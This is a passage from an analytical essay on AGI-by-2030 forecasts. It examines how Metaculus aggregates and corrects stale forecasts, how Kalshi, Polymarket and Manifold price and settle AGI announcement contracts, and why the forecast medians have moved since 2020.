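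The Metaculus leaderboard for Baseline accuracy adds up scores across questions, so someone who wants a high rank is better off forecasting questions that resolve soon. People who forecast weak AGI carefully must have other reasons. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* mentions a desire to be right, to learn and to contribute to a public resource, and says that a question about AGI is among the site's most cited. These motives may well be enough for a first forecast, but they are probably weaker as reasons to keep revising it every few months for years.

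### Old forecasts that still count

A forecast becomes stale when its author stops revising it as things change. Metaculus has several remedies, including letting users withdraw their forecasts, which it recommends to people who don't want to be "on the hook" for updates. A withdrawal can change the combined probability even when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from the site, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the median falls from 60% to 50% when the second user withdraws.

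The site also automatically withdraws forecasts that users neither update nor confirm. By default, this happens after 10% of the question's lifetime, which is one month for a ten-month question but 18 years for the weak AGI question. A forecast made on the weak AGI question in January 2020 would therefore expire in January 2038. Users can choose a different percentage, but the default is too long to remove outdated forecasts by 2030.

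Users can also reaffirm a forecast. The button described in Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* resubmits the old forecast as a new one, so it presumably counts as the most recent and gets the largest weight. This makes sense for a yes-or-no question, but on a date question it can give more weight to an outdated curve. For example, someone who drew a curve in 2025 with a lot of probability on early 2026 might reaffirm it in October 2026 without noticing that those dates have passed.

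### What seeing the crowd's figure does

Averaging many forecasts works because people's errors partly cancel out. If they make the same errors, a larger crowd doesn't help much. Suppose that each forecaster's error has a variance of σ², and that the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ. With N equally weighted forecasters, the variance of the average error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

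If forecasters' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging 1,800 forecasts reduces the variance to 1/1,800 of one person's. If ρ is 0.2, the variance can't fall below a fifth of one person's however many people join, so the crowd is about as reliable as five independent forecasters. The 0.2 is an invented number for illustration. Errors can be correlated because forecasters read the same news or because they copy each other.

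The Metaculus community prediction beats most individual forecasters, so a user who always copied it would get decent scores. To limit copying, Metaculus hides it for a significant period at the start of many tournament questions. On the weak AGI question, it was probably hidden for only two days. Metaculus lists 20 January 2020 as the question's "spot scoring time", which by default is when the community prediction becomes visible. Nearly everyone who has forecast since then could see the current prediction before giving their own, unless they had chosen to hide it in their settings.

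It is unclear how much harm this does. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* looked for herding on Metaculus and found little evidence of it, or at least no sign that it increases with the number of forecasters. Users did tend to predict the median, even after accounting for their preference for multiples of five, but some may have reached that number independently. For a user who knows little about AI, starting from the crowd's figure is also better than guessing. But her forecast then adds to the number of forecasters, and to the weight of recent forecasts, without adding information.

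### From three dates to a probability

In the copy of the weak AGI question dated 26 October 2026, the lower quartile is 23 September 2026, the median is 3 September 2027 and the upper quartile is 1 November 2029. The upper quartile implies roughly a three-in-four chance of weak AGI by 2030. For a more exact figure, we need to estimate how much probability falls in the 61 days between the upper quartile and 1 January 2030.

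One way is to assume that the probability continues to accumulate at its average rate between the median and the upper quartile. That rate is 25 points in 790 days, which gives

75% + 25% × 61/790 ≈ 76.9%

This is probably a little too high, because the distribution thins out toward later dates. Another way is to assume that the remaining probability continues to halve every 790 days, as it did between the median and the upper quartile:

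100% − 25% × 2^(−61/790) ≈ 76.3%

The probability is therefore about 76%, give or take about one percentage point. The error could be larger only if forecasters had put an unusual amount of probability on the last two months of 2029. The method is also fairly reliable when 2030 falls between two quartiles. For example, in a July 2025 copy from Metaculus, the median was 2 May 2027 and the upper quartile was 9 May 2030, and the two assumptions give 72% and 73%.

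### Probability on dates that have passed

A bigger problem is at the other end of the distribution, where the lower quartile was already 33 days in the past on 26 October 2026. From the lower quartile to the median, 25 points of probability cover 345 days, so the total by 26 October was about

25% + 25% × 33/345 ≈ 27.4%

If forecasters left this probability there because they hadn't updated, it is stale and we should remove it. The standard way is to condition on weak AGI not having arrived yet. We subtract the probability on past dates, then rescale what is left so that it adds up to 100%:

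(0.76 − 0.274) / (1 − 0.274) ≈ 0.67

The by-2030 probability falls from 76% to 67%. Interpolation errors change the 67% by only a percentage point or two. The uncertain date of the copy matters slightly more. If the copy is from 26 July, extending the same rate backwards puts about 21% of the probability on dates that have already passed, and the result is about 70%.

But forecasters may have deliberately left probability on past dates, since the official date can be earlier than the day the question resolves. The figure stays at 76% if all of that probability is deliberate, and the same calculation gives 72% if half of it is stale.

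The recency weights offer some evidence about which explanation is better. The question had 1,663 forecasters in July 2025, and Metaculus gave a rounded total of 1,800 in the latest copy, so between 87 and 186 people had joined. If their forecasts still stand, they and anyone who has revised a forecast since July 2025 have at least two-thirds of the weight, and possibly over 90%. A forecast that matched the crowd's in July 2025 and hasn't been updated since would now have about 40% of its probability on dates that have passed. Forecasts that old can therefore account for perhaps 4 to 14 of the 27 points. The rest must come from more recent forecasts. Some of those will also be stale, for example if someone in early 2026 expected weak AGI by the summer and never updated the forecast. Still, removing all 27 points seems too severe, and around 70% is a fair reading.

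The 67% also depends on applying the correction to the crowd as a whole. For example, two forecasters might have equal weight, with one putting 60% on past dates and a total of 90% on dates before 2030, and the other putting nothing on past dates and 60% before 2030. Their combined distribution has 30% in the past and a total of 75% before 2030, which gives 64% after the correction. If each forecaster corrected their own curve instead, they would give 75% and 60%, for an average of 67.5%. Correcting the combined curve gives the first forecaster less influence because she put more probability on weak AGI having arrived by now, and it hasn't. That is arguably right if we want the best estimate, but the site would show a different number if everybody logged in and updated.

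We could learn more from the full curve than from its quartiles. Forecasters who think a particular model already qualifies would produce a spike at its launch date, while forecasts that people have stopped updating would produce a smooth hump across 2025 and 2026. Because the site averages distributions, the spike would be visible even if only a minority were sure about that model.

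## How prediction markets price AGI by 2030

Each prediction-market contract covers one event and one deadline, and its price comes from people trading with each other rather than from an average of their curves. On 8 June 2026, Kalshi's contract on whether any company will announce AGI before 1 January 2030 stood at 71%, according to *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page from Solflare, a crypto wallet whose users can trade Kalshi's contracts. Metaculus implies roughly 76% for weak AGI, but that is a different event, and traders have staked very little money on Kalshi's contract.

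### From a one-dollar contract to a probability

A "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens, and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. Traders set the price on Kalshi through an order book, a list of the prices at which people are offering to trade. If one trader offers 71 cents for "yes" and another offers 29 cents for "no", the exchange matches them, holds their combined dollar and later pays it to whoever was right. Polymarket also uses an order book. Traders can sell before the market resolves, as Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* explains, so someone who buys at 60 cents and sells at 71 makes a profit either way.

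Suppose a trader thinks the event has an 80% chance. A "yes" contract is worth 80 cents to her, so she expects to gain 9 cents by buying one at 71. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain 21 cents by buying "no" at 29. Trading continues until nobody wants to buy more of either side at the current price, and people read the "yes" price as the crowd's probability.

This reading depends on how much each person bets. If all traders stake the same amount on whichever side looks cheap to them, 71% of them must be on "yes", because every "yes" at 71 cents needs a matching "no" at 29 cents. We can conclude only that these traders think the probability is above 71% and the rest think it is below. If the first group thinks it is only just above and the rest think it is zero, the average belief is about 50%. If the first group is certain of "yes" and the rest are just below 71%, the average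 is about 92%. The economist Charles Manski pointed out this problem in 2006. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that people usually bet more when they disagree more with the price, and showed that in a standard model of such traders the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. That is reassuring for a busy market, though a rich trader still counts for more than a poor one, whereas on Metaculus they would count the same.

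The displayed percentage is also approximate. If the highest offer to buy "yes" is 66 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 76, a site might display the midpoint, 71%, although nobody can trade at that price. According to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), a Brazilian guide to one of Kalshi's AI markets, the buying price, the selling price and the displayed probability can all differ.

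Manifold, whose play money is called mana (Ṁ), uses an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. This solves a practical problem for small markets, because a user can bet even when nobody else is around to take the other side. In the simplest version, the program holds a pool of Y "yes" shares and N "no" shares, keeps the product Y × N constant and quotes a probability of

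N / (Y + N)

A pool with 100 "yes" and 100 "no" shares gives a probability of 50%. If a user bets Ṁ50 on "yes", the program turns her mana into 50 "yes" and 50 "no" shares and adds them to the pool, which now has 150 of each. It then gives her "yes" shares until the product of the two share counts is back at 10,000. That leaves 66.7 "yes" shares in the pool, so she receives 83.3, at an average price of Ṁ0.60. The new probability is 150/216.7, or 69%.

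A single modest bet has moved the forecast by 19 points. Manifold's actual formula is slightly more general, so that a market can start at a probability other than 50%, but bets still move the probability in the same way, and they move it less when the pool is bigger. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one user's Ṁ500 bet on "no", half the Ṁ1,000 that new users get, took the probability from 23% to 15%.

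### How little money is behind the price

According to a site that collects market prices, Kalshi's before-2030 contract traded near 58 cents in April 2026, with open interest (the total value of outstanding contracts) of only about $1,500. That amount may have grown since, but it would have to be far larger to matter to a professional trader.

Kalshi attracts plenty of money, including for bets on AI. The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts* reports nearly $18 billion of trading on the site in May 2026. By 14 August, according to Lance!, users had traded more than $8.7 million on which company would have the best AI model at the end of the year. That contract settles within months, based on a public ranking, while the AGI contract could tie up a trader's money for more than three years and then end in an argument about wording.

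Shorter-term AGI contracts have attracted more interest. Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025 had $358,000 of trading over its life, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, a page of transaction records. Trading volume isn't comparable to open interest, though, because the same contract can change hands many times. Kalshi and Polymarket, which both use real money, gave similar prices for an OpenAI announcement before 2027. Kalshi's was 15% on 3 April 2026, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, and Polymarket's was 14% in May. The same Kalshi listing showed prices of 26% for an announcement before 2028 and 44% for one before 2030.

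Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 column on prediction markets, argues for trusting a market's price based on how many people and how much money are behind it. Several thousand people had invested $6 million in a market on whether Iran's leader would lose power, so the column reasons that they had probably found the best available probability. The same argument gives us hardly any reason to trust a market with $1,500.

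The prices of related contracts can be inconsistent. An announcement before April 2028 is also an announcement before July 2028, so the July contract should be worth at least as much as the April one. But on 28 March 2026, PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) listed the April contract at 51% and the July contract at 48%.

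Anyone able to trade at those prices could have made a riskless profit by buying July "yes" for 48 cents and April "no" for 49 cents, a total of 97 cents.

| First announcement | July "yes" pays | April "no" pays | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before April 2028 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| April to June 2028 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| July 2028 or later, or never | $0 | $1 | $1 |

The pair cost 97 cents and always pays at least a dollar. In a busy market, traders would keep buying until the gap closed. Here the guaranteed profit was 3 cents, and a trader might have to wait two years for it. That is a return of about 1.5% a year before fees, and a savings account may well pay more. Even a trader who found enough sellers to buy 1,500 pairs would make only $45. The displayed prices may also have come from trades made at different times, so the profit may never have been available.

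A June listing had the same problem, with the before-2030 contract near 72 cents and the before-2031 contract at 69. On 8 June, Solflare's prices for the two were in the right order, at 71 and 73 cents. Errors like this appear and disappear as a few people trade.

Even when contracts with later deadlines have higher prices, the gaps between those prices don't mean much. If nobody has announced AGI by the start of 2029, the implied chance of an announcement that year is the market's probability for "before 2030" minus its probability for "before 2029", divided by the probability of no announcement before 2029. We can compare this figure on two dates.

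| Chance of a first announcement, if none has come by then | From prices of 28 March | From prices of 8 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| During 2029 | 1/44 ≈ 2% | 7/36 ≈ 19% |
| During 2030 | 5/43 ≈ 12% | 2/29 ≈ 7% |

In March the prices implied that an announcement was much less likely in 2029 than in 2030, but by June they implied the opposite. Thin trading is a much more likely reason for this reversal than any news about AI in those ten weeks. It may also have contributed to the before-2030 contract's rise from 57% to 71% over the same period, but all of the longer contracts rose together, which suggests that at least part of the rise was a real change of opinion.

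### What it costs to wait until 2030

Suppose that a trader thinks the probability is 75%, and that about 3.1 years remain until January 2030. She could earn 4% a year elsewhere, so a dollar in 2030 is worth less to her than a dollar today:

1/1.04^3.1 ≈ 0.886

A "yes" contract is therefore worth 0.75 × 0.886 ≈ 66 cents to her, and she buys it only below that price. A "no" contract is worth 0.25 × 0.886 ≈ 22 cents, so she buys "no" only when "yes" costs more than 78 cents. When "yes" costs between 66 and 78 cents, she buys neither. If every trader shared her opinion, the price could stay anywhere in that range, and we couldn't tell from it that they all believed the probability was 75%.

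The range of figures for the same 75% belief widens quickly if traders want a higher return, as many would for money they can't easily get back.

| Yearly return the trader wants | Buys "yes" below | Buys "no" when "yes" is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 75 cents | 75 cents |
| 1% | 73 cents | 76 cents |
| 4% | 66 cents | 78 cents |
| 10% | 56 cents | 81 cents |

We can also work out which beliefs fit a given price. On 8 June there were almost 3.6 years left. At 71 cents, a trader who wanted a return of 4% a year would buy "yes" only if she believed the probability was above 82%, and "no" only if she believed it was below 67%, so she would have no reason to trade if her estimate was in between.

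These calculations assume that both sides wait until 2030 to be paid, but "yes" pays soon after an announcement, while "no" can't pay before the deadline. If our trader expects any announcement to come in about a year and a half, "yes" is worth 71 cents to her instead of 66. This makes the range narrower and shifts it upward. Either side can also sell early, but the next buyer will want a discount for the remaining wait.

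Interest on open positions reduces the problem. Kalshi introduced it in 2024, at a rate it can change. If the exchange pays 4% a year, a trader who wants 4% loses nothing by waiting, so she can trade on her real opinion. If it pays 3%, she needs only about 1% a year more from the contract, and the range shrinks from 66–78 cents to 73–76. Interest at these rates isn't enough for someone who wants 10%, or someone who would rather bet on tonight's match. Mana, which is play money, can't be put in a savings account, but mana committed until 2030 still isn't available for other bets.

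Discounting also has a predictable direction. If a trader believes the probability is q, and a future dollar is worth d today, the middle of her range is

½ + d × (q − ½)

Since d is less than 1, the midpoint is always closer to 50% than her belief is. With d = 0.886, a belief of 75% gives a midpoint of about 72 cents, and a belief of 10% gives about 15 cents. So we should expect prices for distant events to be too low when the event is likely and too high when it is unlikely.

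In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013), Lionel Page and Robert Clemen studied a large set of real transactions. They found that prices were reasonably well calibrated when a contract was close to its end, but significantly biased for events further away, with likely events priced too low and unlikely ones too high. They also found that only traders with fairly low discount rates could profit from the error, which helps to explain why it persists. Most evidence for the accuracy of prediction markets comes from elections and other events days or weeks away, so it is of limited use for judging a contract with three years to run.

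If the same bias affects Kalshi's AGI contract, a price of 71 cents would correspond to a true frequency somewhat above 71%. I wouldn't adjust the figure, though, because the bias is an average over many markets, and a single bet of a few hundred dollars could easily move this contract's price by more.

### Announcing AGI and having it

Kalshi's contract pays if a company officially announces before the deadline that it has achieved AGI. Solflare's copy of the rules requires the announcement to state this explicitly, and excludes phrases such as "AGI-like", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI". The claim doesn't have to be true, and the rules don't define AGI.

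The company doesn't have to be a leading AI developer either. It can be private, as long as at least two of the listed business news sources cover its financing or profile. This rule excludes a company registered just to win the bet, but a start-up with a few articles about its latest funding round would qualify. If enough companies are looking for attention, one of them could settle the contract with a press release that most researchers wouldn't take seriously.

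Conversely, a company might build a system that most people would call AGI and avoid the word. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the company launched that model. The word can also have legal consequences, so lawyers might influence the date of an announcement more than engineers do. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, notes that clauses in large contracts at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft depend on whether somebody has "achieved" AGI.

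Two executives have already made statements that came close to settling a contract. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman had defined AGI as a system that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang pointed out that the definition didn't require the company to last, and gave 100,000 AI agents a zero percent chance of building Nvidia. Six days after the interview came out, Kalshi's before-2030 contract was trading at 57%, so traders didn't think his remark had settled it.

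In September, after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Fox Business, which published the report, is one of the sources Kalshi can use to verify an announcement. But Huang was praising a model that OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips, and he wasn't announcing an achievement by Nvidia.

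Greg Brockman's statements are harder to dismiss, because he is OpenAI's president and was talking about OpenAI's own model. At the launch briefing on 3 September, he predicted that people would look back on "about this time", and perhaps this model, as the point when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*). A few days later, while sharing Huang's claim, he wrote that "we're now moving into the AGI era", whether one dates it to this model, the last one or the next one (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

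OpenAI didn't formally claim this in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Whether Brockman's words count as an announcement depends on the contract.

| Contract | What has to happen | Would Brockman's words count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kalshi, any company | A company officially and explicitly announces that it has achieved AGI | Probably not |
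| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI as the source | Probably not |
| Polymarket, OpenAI, 2025 wording | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created an AGI | Arguable |
| Manifold, OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI or a top executive claims to have achieved AGI | Probably, if he had said it in 2025 |

Manifold's rules name Brockman as an example of a top executive. On Kalshi, the word "personally" and the vague phrase "the AGI era" would both count against him.

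There seem to be no reports that Brockman's or Huang's statements led any contract to pay out or traders to formally dispute one. The headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* (2026), published on 7 September, referred to what crypto bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027. That suggests Polymarket's contract was still open four days after Brockman's briefing. Kalshi's prices from March to June predate Astra, and its current prices could be quite different.

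None of this settles whether Astra is AGI. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, an AGI has to work largely on its own and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. These scores are impressive, but they don't show that Astra outperforms people at most jobs. Marcus objected that Huang had offered no evidence or definition, and said Astra met only one or two of the ten points in Marcus's own definition.

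Some Manifold markets are about capability instead. One, *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?*, requires a public demonstration of a single system that performs at expert level in at least five domains and learns new tasks without retraining, among other conditions. It stood at 50% in May 2026, but users had traded only Ṁ291 on it, so the figure reflects the opinion of a handful of people. Another Manifold market on AGI before 2030 stood at 61% in April 2025. The two markets define AGI differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that users have become more sceptical.

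One advantage of contracts on announcements is that an announcement has a clear date. In June 2026, Polymarket traders disagreed about whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by 31 May. It had, but it reported the sale on 1 June. According to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026), the market resolved to "no" even though its rules referred to the date of the sale, and traders disputed that result as well. Questions about capability, including the one on weak AGI, could lead to similar disputes over dates.

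People inside a company can also know about an announcement in advance. The Information has reported that companies are rushing to stop employees from using confidential information on prediction markets, and Kalshi's rules forbid anyone with important non-public information from trading this contract. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but should make prices more accurate. If so, the ban should make prices less accurate by keeping out some of the best-informed people. This matters most for contracts that end soon, since even OpenAI's staff can't know what the company will announce in 2029.

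### Who decides whether a contract pays

Kalshi settles its own contracts. According to The Paypers, one employee enters the outcome, a second makes an independent determination, and an AI agent checks whether both match its own answer. Difficult cases can go to the chief regulatory officer. Kalshi can be very literal. It settled a market on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call as "no" because the executive said "Warner Brothers". Kalshi is therefore unlikely to accept "the AGI era" as a statement that a company has achieved AGI.

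Polymarket sends disputes to UMA, where holders of a digital token vote on the answer and those with more tokens get more votes. The Wall Street Journal analysed a year of these votes in an article that Mint republished as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. It linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one dispute out of five, at least one voter had bet on the result. UMA fines people who vote with the minority, which is supposed to encourage correct answers but also rewards guessing how the largest holders will vote. A Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote. A contract about whether somebody has announced AGI seems much more likely than average to go to a vote.

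The wording of Polymarket's 2025 contract made its outcome easier to dispute. Its main source was official information from OpenAI or its representative, but it also allowed for a consensus of credible reporting, and the two can conflict. *What to do when prediction markets fail*, a newsletter from the investment firm a16z crypto, describes a contract with more than $6 million traded on Venezuela's presidential election, where the government declared one winner and outside observers alleged fraud. After the Astra briefing, some newspapers reported that OpenAI was claiming AGI had arrived, but its launch materials made no such claim.

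As a16z crypto points out, when rulings are unreliable, prices mix the probability of the event with traders' guesses about the ruling. Suppose traders see a 60% chance of a plain announcement before 2030, a 25% chance of nothing clearer than Brockman's remarks, and a 15% chance of no claim. If they think a vague claim has a 30% chance of counting, "yes" is worth 60 + 0.3 × 25 = 67.5 cents, ignoring the cost of waiting. If the exchange then rules that vague claims never count, the price should drop to 60 cents, even if traders' views about AI haven't changed.

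## Why the estimates move

The Metaculus median for weak AGI has ranged from January 2026 to 2050. It moves when forecasters change their minds about AI, but also when time passes without a qualifying system, when forecasters interpret the criteria differently, and when the group of forecasters changes.

### The forecast since 2020

The early medians in the table below come from people who quoted the forecast at the time. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the medians for early 2020, March 2022 and spring 2023. Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) and several comments on it give those for August 2020, October 2021 and 12 April 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) gives the median for 18 April 2022, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the one for October 2022. The later medians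 come from Metaculus itself.

| Date of reading | Forecasters | Median | Quartiles | Chance before 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | about 20 | 2050 | | |
| August 2020 | | 2032 | | |
| October 2021 | | 2047 | | |
| March 2022 | 284 | October 2042 | | |
| 12 April 2022 | 354 | 2036 | | |
| 18 April 2022 | | 2033 | | |
| 31 October 2022 | | 2028 | | |
| Spring 2023 | 747 | January 2026 | | |
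| Probably 2024 | 1,516 | 12 Nov 2027 | 12 Dec 2025 – 22 Jun 2032 | 62% |
| Probably 2024 | 1,523 | 21 Oct 2027 | 25 Dec 2025 – 30 Mar 2032 | 62% |
| 22 December 2024 | 1,531 | 30 May 2027 | 29 Oct 2025 – 30 Jan 2031 | 68% |
| 18 July 2025 | 1,663 | 2 May 2027 | 28 Dec 2025 – 9 May 2030 | 72% |
| 31 August 2025 | 1,674 | 19 Apr 2027 | 9 Jan 2026 – 5 Jun 2030 | 72% |
| 30 October 2025 | about 1,700 | 17 Oct 2027 | | |
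| February 2026 | | 20 Feb 2028 | | |
| March 2026 | | 11 Apr 2028 | | |
| 20 June 2026 | about 1,700 | 23 Jun 2028 | 11 Nov 2026 – Mar 2032 | 60% |
| July 2026 | about 1,800 | 23 Aug 2028 | | |
| 26 October 2026 | about 1,800 | 3 Sep 2027 | 23 Sep 2026 – 1 Nov 2029 | 76% |

The probabilities depend on interpolating between quartiles, so each could be off by a point or two.

A search index lists the copy with 1,523 forecasters under February 2025, but Metaculus already had 1,531 forecasters on 22 December 2024, so that copy is probably from before then. The copy with 1,516 must be older still. The separate July reading also makes it much more likely that the newest copy is from October.

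### Time passing without the event

On 31 August 2025, the quartiles of Metaculus's forecast for the arrival of weak AGI were 9 January 2026, 19 April 2027 and 5 June 2030. If no system has qualified by 9 January 2026, a forecaster who shared the crowd's view and has learned nothing else should remove the 25% probability she had given to earlier dates and rescale the rest to total 100%.

Her new median has 37.5 of the remaining 75 points on each side. It is halfway between 19 April 2027 and 5 June 2030 if probability accumulates evenly between them, which gives about 10 November 2028. Her probability for 2030 becomes

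(0.716 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.62

Her median becomes almost 19 months later and her by-2030 probability falls from 72% to 62%, although she is no more sceptical about AI than before. The exact median depends on the interpolation. If the remaining probability instead halves at a steady rate after the old median, the new median is in August 2028.

The estimate shifted by 19 months after a wait of just over four months for two reasons. The distribution has a long tail, so removing the earliest dates leaves mostly late ones. Some of the first quarter of the probability was also probably on dates before 31 August 2025, so part of the correction should have been made earlier.

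The fall to 62% doesn't mean that 72% was a mistake. In August she thought there was a 25% chance that her probability would rise to 100% by 9 January, because a system had qualified, and a 75% chance that it would fall to 62%. The average of these is

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 62.1% ≈ 71.6%

which is where she started. Each month without the event should lower the by-2030 probability a little, unless encouraging news makes up for it.

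The median can also stay the same distance in the future for a long time, even if forecasters are being reasonable. From October 2025 to July 2026, it was always about two years away. If a forecaster thinks the chance of arrival is the same every month, about 2.8%, her median will stay 24 months ahead until the event happens. Her probability of arrival by 2030 will still fall, from 76% when 50 months remain to 29% when 12 remain. It is therefore useful to track the probability for a fixed deadline as well as the median.

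We can compare the 2026 readings with what the August 2025 forecast would have become if time had passed and nothing else had changed. We assume a mid-month date for the February and March rows.

| Date | Median from waiting alone | Actual median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | December 2028 | February 2028 |
| March 2026 | January 2029 | April 2028 |
| 20 June 2026 | May 2029 | June 2028 |
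| 26 July 2026 | July 2029 | August 2028 |
| 26 October 2026 | November 2029 | September 2027 |

The median's move from April 2027 to June 2028 does not show that the crowd became more doubtful about AI, because the passage of time without weak AGI would alone have moved it even later. Similarly, the probability of weak AGI by 2030 fell from 72% to 60% by June, but the passage of time alone would have lowered it to 57%.

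It is less clear that forecasters became more optimistic in that period. If nobody had updated, the median would have stayed at 19 April 2027, so a mix of careful updates and stale forecasts would also produce a date between then and May 2029.

Something other than the passage of time raised the forecast between July and October. Time passing without weak AGI would have lowered the probability of its arrival by 2030 to about 52% by October, but the actual figure was 76%. That figure is still 67% if we treat all the probability on past dates as outdated and remove it.

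### News about what AI can do

New AI models are the obvious explanation, and the largest moves did coincide with important releases.

| Period | Move of the median | Releases and results in that period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March to 18 April 2022 | 2042 to 2033 | Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 |
| April to October 2022 | 2033 to 2028 | Gato |
| October 2022 to spring 2023 | 2028 to January 2026 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
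| July to October 2026 | August 2028 to September 2027 | GPT-6 Astra, several results in mathematics |

The estimate in the last row moved by almost a year in three months. On 3 September, ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what the best models can do, though it didn't claim that Astra was AGI. Todd (2026) lists other news from the same weeks in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September. That month an AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, although formally validating the proof may take years. By October there were claims of solutions to hundreds of other open problems.

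That leaves too many possible causes. We also have only two readings, one in July and one in October, so we don't know whether the median fell before or after Astra came out. If it had already fallen by the end of August, the launch could have caused the fall only through rumours.

The details of the question don't identify the cause either. The mathematical results have little bearing on it, because weak AGI requires only school mathematics, which the best models could very likely do already. Astra's run at Montezuma's Revenge is more relevant to the criteria. However, the strong AGI question doesn't include that game, and its median moved even further between June and October, from February 2033 to November 2030. That suggests a general rise in optimism about AI, or a change in the crowd that affected both questions.

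Discussion of the question increased, from 52 new comments in the eight months before 20 June 2026 to 65 in the four months after. Metaculus lets users list "key factors" that would bring the date forward or delay it. These could help explain a move, but users don't always take the list seriously. In October 2025, the top factor was China starting a war with Taiwan, and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna ranked above delays in connecting data centres to the electricity grid.

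The sharp drop in the estimated time to weak AGI in April 2022 shows how hard it is to find a cause, even when several explanations are available. The estimate fell so fast that New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) later had "Update: 2029!!" added to its headline. Three advances had been announced around then: DALL-E 2, which made pictures from descriptions; PaLM, a large language model; and the Chinchilla paper, which showed how to get better results from the same computing power. Astral Codex Ten found it strange that these had halved the estimated time remaining, from about 20 years to about 10, when there had been four or five equally exciting advances in the previous decade.

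The column also raised the possibility of an information cascade, in which people in a small community become more confident because the others seem confident. That same month, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk with a large following among Metaculus's AI forecasters, published a post saying that he expected AI to kill probably everyone, relatively soon. The post added little to what he had already said about timelines, but it frightened many readers. A cascade is plausible, because an earlier debate involving Yudkowsky had moved the forecast on a related Metaculus question by a few percentage points.

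The trend may also have turned months before the releases that people usually credit. A commenter on the forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) noted that the strong AGI forecast had drifted later throughout 2021, then seemed to reverse in about December. The commenter couldn't remember anything pivotal from that month. A turning point judged from a graph is rough evidence, but an explanation that begins with PaLM in April 2022 would not account for it.

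We would need each user's dated forecasts, and preferably their reasons, to separate the causes. If people who had never heard of Yudkowsky changed their forecasts as much as his readers did, the cascade would be a poor explanation. But public copies of the question contain only the combined figure.

### How people read the criteria

Some news changes the forecast mainly because of how the question is worded. One forecaster said his main doubt had been whether anybody would bother to build a single system that could handle both language and games. He thought AI might be capable of meeting the criteria well before anyone combined the abilities. Then in May 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could chat and play Atari games, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. Much of that eight-year change came from his view of what researchers would choose to build, rather than his view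 of AI progress.

People also differ over whether to follow the question's exact wording or its intent. In March 2023, a commenter asked why Metaculus was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft researchers had already claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. The reply was that the question is about four specific tests. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* concludes that Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, satisfied the original intention of the Montezuma's Revenge criterion, although it struggled with the exact challenge. Forecasters who accept that reading see one less obstacle to weak AGI than those who require the agent to explore all 24 rooms.

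These differences can change a forecast by many percentage points. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that a system able to pass all four tests will exist before 2030, and a 67% chance that, if it does, somebody will demonstrate it properly in time. Her forecast is 0.90 × 0.67 ≈ 60%. Then she rereads the rules and notices that a credible statement by the developers would be enough, so she raises the second number to 85%. Her forecast rises to about 76%, although her opinion of AI hasn't changed. That increase is as large as the whole rise between June and October 2026.

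When Metaculus edits or clarifies a question, it can shift everyone's forecasts in the same direction at once. Removing the limit on SAT papers should have made the forecast date earlier, and clarifying that the Turing test needs informed judges should have made it later. We don't have dates for these changes, so we can't look for their effects in the table.

### Who is forecasting

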